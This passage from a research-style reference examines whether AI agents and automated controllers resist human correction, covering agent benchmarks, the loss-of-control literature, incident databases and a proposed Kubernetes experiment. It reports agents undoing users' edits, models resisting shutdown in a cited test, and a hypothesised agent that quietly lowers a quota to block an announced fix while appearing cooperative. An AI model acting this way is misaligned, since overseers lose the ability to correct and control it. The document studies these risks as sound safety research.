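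A replica controller would have removed the edit every time. The agents sometimes removed or replaced it, sometimes built on it, and sometimes inspected it without doing either. One model, Kimi K2.6, counteracted the user's last edit in 80 per cent of the runs examined. Neither this figure nor the 63.3 per cent, which comes only from failures, is a general rate of deference or resistance.

The edits worked against the task, so an agent usually had to undo them to succeed under this scoring. Training agents only on such cases would reward them for reversing human changes. Developers would also need to include cases in which the user's edit should override the original task.

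Some apparent resistance to correction may be poor planning. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 on professional desktop software. Both did best when users gave concrete corrections and worse when an interruption forced them to change plans. They rarely asked for clarification and often seemed to commit too firmly to a first guess. If poor planning is the cause, more capable agents should be easier to correct.

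#### A model of the overseer

A capable agent can work out why someone made a change, which a simple controller can't do. Automation researchers consider this essential for working with people. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) lists ten conditions for effective teams of people and machines. The machines must be directable, able to negotiate goals, and able to adequately model the other participants' intentions and actions.

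An agent that met these conditions could leave an engineer's extra replicas alone because it understood that a product launch was coming. The same understanding would let it foresee that the engineer was about to remove some of its own replicas, and make the removal less likely. Greater ability could therefore make an agent less likely to reverse an engineer's changes while also enabling it to prevent them. In Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown test, the three most capable models resisted most, but Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of one task.

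Simple controllers neither predict corrections nor compare possible outcomes, so they provide no evidence about whether capable agents would try to prevent correction. The argument that capable agents would do so has to rest on premises about how agents value their futures, and those premises need their own evidence.

If an agent uses feedback to hold a system at a target and has no information about who changed the system or why, it will tend to undo the change, however intelligent it is. Intelligence helps only when the relevant information is available and the agent is disposed to act on it. For example, if an engineer adds two replicas without leaving a note, a very capable agent may remove them, just as a very simple control loop would.

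### Losing control without resistance

People can lose control to a system that neither resists them nor resembles a capable agent. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about without any action don't count, so nobody controls the sunrise. In their account, a person or group needs four things to be in control:

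- the ability to set goals and change them later,
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening,
- requisite variety, meaning enough capacity and enough different responses to deal with whatever disturbances arise,
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the system's parts.

People can lose control of a system even if no machine gains it. Two booksellers' automatic pricing programs raised the price of one book on Amazon's marketplace to more than $23 million. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, ordinary trading algorithms entered a feedback loop that briefly made prices fall sharply. A court can lose control of its caseload if AI produces fake evidence faster than people can check it. None of these cases requires superintelligence, and the first two did not require AI.

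Chin and colleagues also describe how a goal can become hard to change without any resistance from the machine. An organisation that buys an expensive AI system that works well for its original purpose may keep it when the purpose changes, because replacing it costs too much. Staff may also have lost the skills to work without the system, which would limit the usefulness of an off switch. In three trials that Chin and colleagues cite, people practised with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. On fractions, they solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant.

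The argument succeeds partly because it defines loss of control so broadly. Chin and colleagues count missing a train as a loss of control, so we should expect simple systems to be able to cause one. They deal with this breadth by asking who lost control, and of which goal. At Reddit, engineers lost control of their autoscaler and then of the site, but the company soon recovered. Chin and colleagues care most about whether a failure dies out or grows. Both happen in the earlier models, where a single controller's error usually shrinks on each pass, but two strong controllers with the same target can make theirs grow.

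One of their weaker examples is the Kiro incident, which they treat as an AI agent resetting AWS's goals, with devastating consequences. Amazon disputes the scale of the damage, and the reported facts fit a drastic choice of means better than a new goal. The main point doesn't depend on this case. It doesn't need any of the four premises either, because it is about what people can do, however the machine is built. For the same reason, it can't be used to show that capable agents will resist correction.

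### The incident record

Real incidents might show how often automation hinders people. The largest relevant collection is the Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID, which gathers public reports of software failures. Nash, who heads it, searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automation", "load balancer", "self-healing", "retry storm" and "alerting", and found 459. After a first round of coding, in which researchers label what each report describes, 189 remained. In 75 per cent of the incidents involving automation, people had to intervene to resolve the problem.

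This figure includes interventions that no controller opposed, such as restarting a crashed server, so it is not a rate of resistance. Nash used a separate label for automation that hindered the repair, which is closer to the question here, but the slides give no percentage for it. Even that label could cover cases where an outage disables repair tools, as at AWS in 2025, which hinders engineers without any controller reversing what they did.

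The 75 per cent is not a failure rate for automation either, because successful repairs seldom lead to a public report. Suppose controllers deal with 10,000 faults and repair 9,800 of them without help. Hardly anyone notices these, so companies publish reports on only 49 of them. The other 200 faults need people, and companies publish reports on 147 of those. Of the 196 published reports, 75 per cent describe human intervention, although only 2 per cent of the faults needed it.

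Nolan (2021), in *Gazing into the VOID*, welcomed the database but cautioned that public reports may be biased or incomplete. Many more incidents are avoided or caught early than occur, and nobody can count the ones that don't happen. When the database held over 1,800 reports from close to 600 organisations, InfoQ noted that few of them described near misses. Liu and colleagues likewise consider their own collection of Kubernetes failures too narrow for a complete quantitative study.

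Public reports can also undercount resistance. If a controller reverts an engineer's fix after five seconds, the engineer may edit the file in Git and forget about it. Such reversals could happen every day without anyone reporting them publicly.

The record is better evidence that certain mechanisms exist than of how common they are. To estimate a rate of resistance, researchers would have to count every attempted correction, including the ones that worked. The record also supports an older observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom Nash quotes, that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. People who rarely operate a system by hand must take over when it fails, and they are likely to need more knowledge then than in normal use.

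### A proposed experiment

A controlled experiment could supply that count. The design below is this reference's own proposal, not a published study, and its numbers are illustrative.

Three systems take turns managing the same service on the same cluster. Each can change the number of replicas once a minute and has to keep average processor use near 50 per cent.

- The fixed-rule controller uses the Kubernetes autoscaler's formula.
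- The learned autoscaler is a small program trained by reinforcement learning on simulated load. Its goal exists only in the reward used in training, so it has no target setting to edit.
- The language-model agent has the goal in its written instructions, and a separate program prompts it every minute. It can look up who made each change to the cluster.

All three can also change a quota that limits how many pods the service may run, so they can block a correction in advance.

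Each run has four steps:

1. The load stays constant until the system settles at three replicas.
2. An engineer raises the number to six by hand, to prepare for a launch that does not yet show in the measurements.
3. If the system undoes the change, the engineer repeats it, up to five times in total.
4. The engineer orders the system to stop, then restarts the machine it runs on.

The fixed-rule controller predictably reverses the fix on its next pass, all five times. With six replicas, average use falls to 25 per cent, so its rule gives 6 × 25 ÷ 50 = 3 replicas. This controller is the baseline for the other two.

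#### What to measure

Time to reversal is the number of passes before the system removes any of the engineer's replicas. The number of repeated reversals shows whether the system keeps opposing the same person, stops, or asks for an explanation.

Measuring peak resource use requires a separate set of runs in which the target is temporarily out of reach. In these runs, the load doubles and new replicas fail to start for ten minutes. Six replicas would be enough once they worked. A fixed rule that counts unready replicas as using nothing requests only six, so any higher number is overuse in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

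A stop order still holds after a restart if the system makes no further changes until a person tells it to resume. Half the runs should include a configuration manager that restarts the system automatically, as Puppet did at Reddit, so that the researchers can distinguish a system restarted by the manager from one that restarted itself. A language-model agent might also find the record of the stop order and remain idle after a restart. A simple controller would do this only if a developer had written a rule for it.

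#### Detecting foresight

In some runs, the researchers notify the system ten minutes beforehand that an engineer will change the number of replicas. In others, they send a notice of similar length about something irrelevant, such as a weekly report. Only the notices differ, as the earlier test for foresight requires, and the researchers compare how the system behaves during those ten minutes.

An agent with foresight can help the engineer by starting extra replicas early, or prevent the fix by lowering the quota to three. The researchers should count these responses separately.

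The learned autoscaler needs the notice as an input during training, or it could not respond to the notice. It should be trained in two versions, one with human fixes that lower its reward and one without them. If only the version trained with fixes lowers the quota, its training history is the likely cause.

#### Testing the premises

Two more conditions test whether feedback towards a fixed target is the cause. In one, the engineer makes the fix and changes the target to 25 per cent, which makes six the right number of replicas. In the other, the measurements stay frozen at 50 per cent, so the system has no error to correct. The fixed-rule controller should leave the fix alone in both. The learned autoscaler can be tested only with frozen measurements, because changing its target would mean retraining it.

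| Premise | Result that would support it | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers observably resist correction | The fixed-rule controller undoes the fix every time | It often leaves the fix in place |
| Feedback towards a fixed target is the cause | Reversals stop when the target changes or the measurements freeze | Reversals continue in both conditions |
| Capable agents share this structure | The agent's reversals depend on the error and the target, as the controller's do | They depend mainly on wording or on earlier messages |
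| The effects are similar at greater ability | Stronger models undo the fix as often as weaker ones, or more often | Stronger models keep the fix or ask about it |

Testing the last premise requires two sets of instructions and several language models of different strength, preferably from the same family so that differences in training matter less. An agent told only to keep processor use near 50 per cent is obeying when it removes extra replicas that engineers added. If it is also told that engineers may override it, removing them is much better evidence of resistance.

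Existing test environments could provide most of the equipment. *SREGym* (2026) runs realistic applications on Kubernetes alongside ordinary operator programs, and accepts any agent that can use the standard command-line tool. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) keeps agents working continuously while faults overlap, and scores them from sealed recordings. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) injects known faults into running clusters, so researchers can compare an agent's account with the true state. A small cluster should be enough, because the conflicts that Liu and colleagues modelled all appeared with at most three machines and six pods.

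*When Users Change Their Mind* pairs each interrupted run with an uninterrupted one, which is a useful precedent for the analysis. Without that comparison, an agent that fails after a correction may look resistant when it would have failed anyway. If no agent prevented correction in 100 runs of a condition, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, so detecting rare cases would take many more runs. Models might also recognise the experiment as a test and behave better than they would in deployment.

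The most troubling result would be if an agent accepted every unannounced fix but lowered the quota before an announced one. It would look more cooperative than the fixed-rule controller on time to reversal and repeated reversals, and only the runs with a notice would show it lowering the quota.
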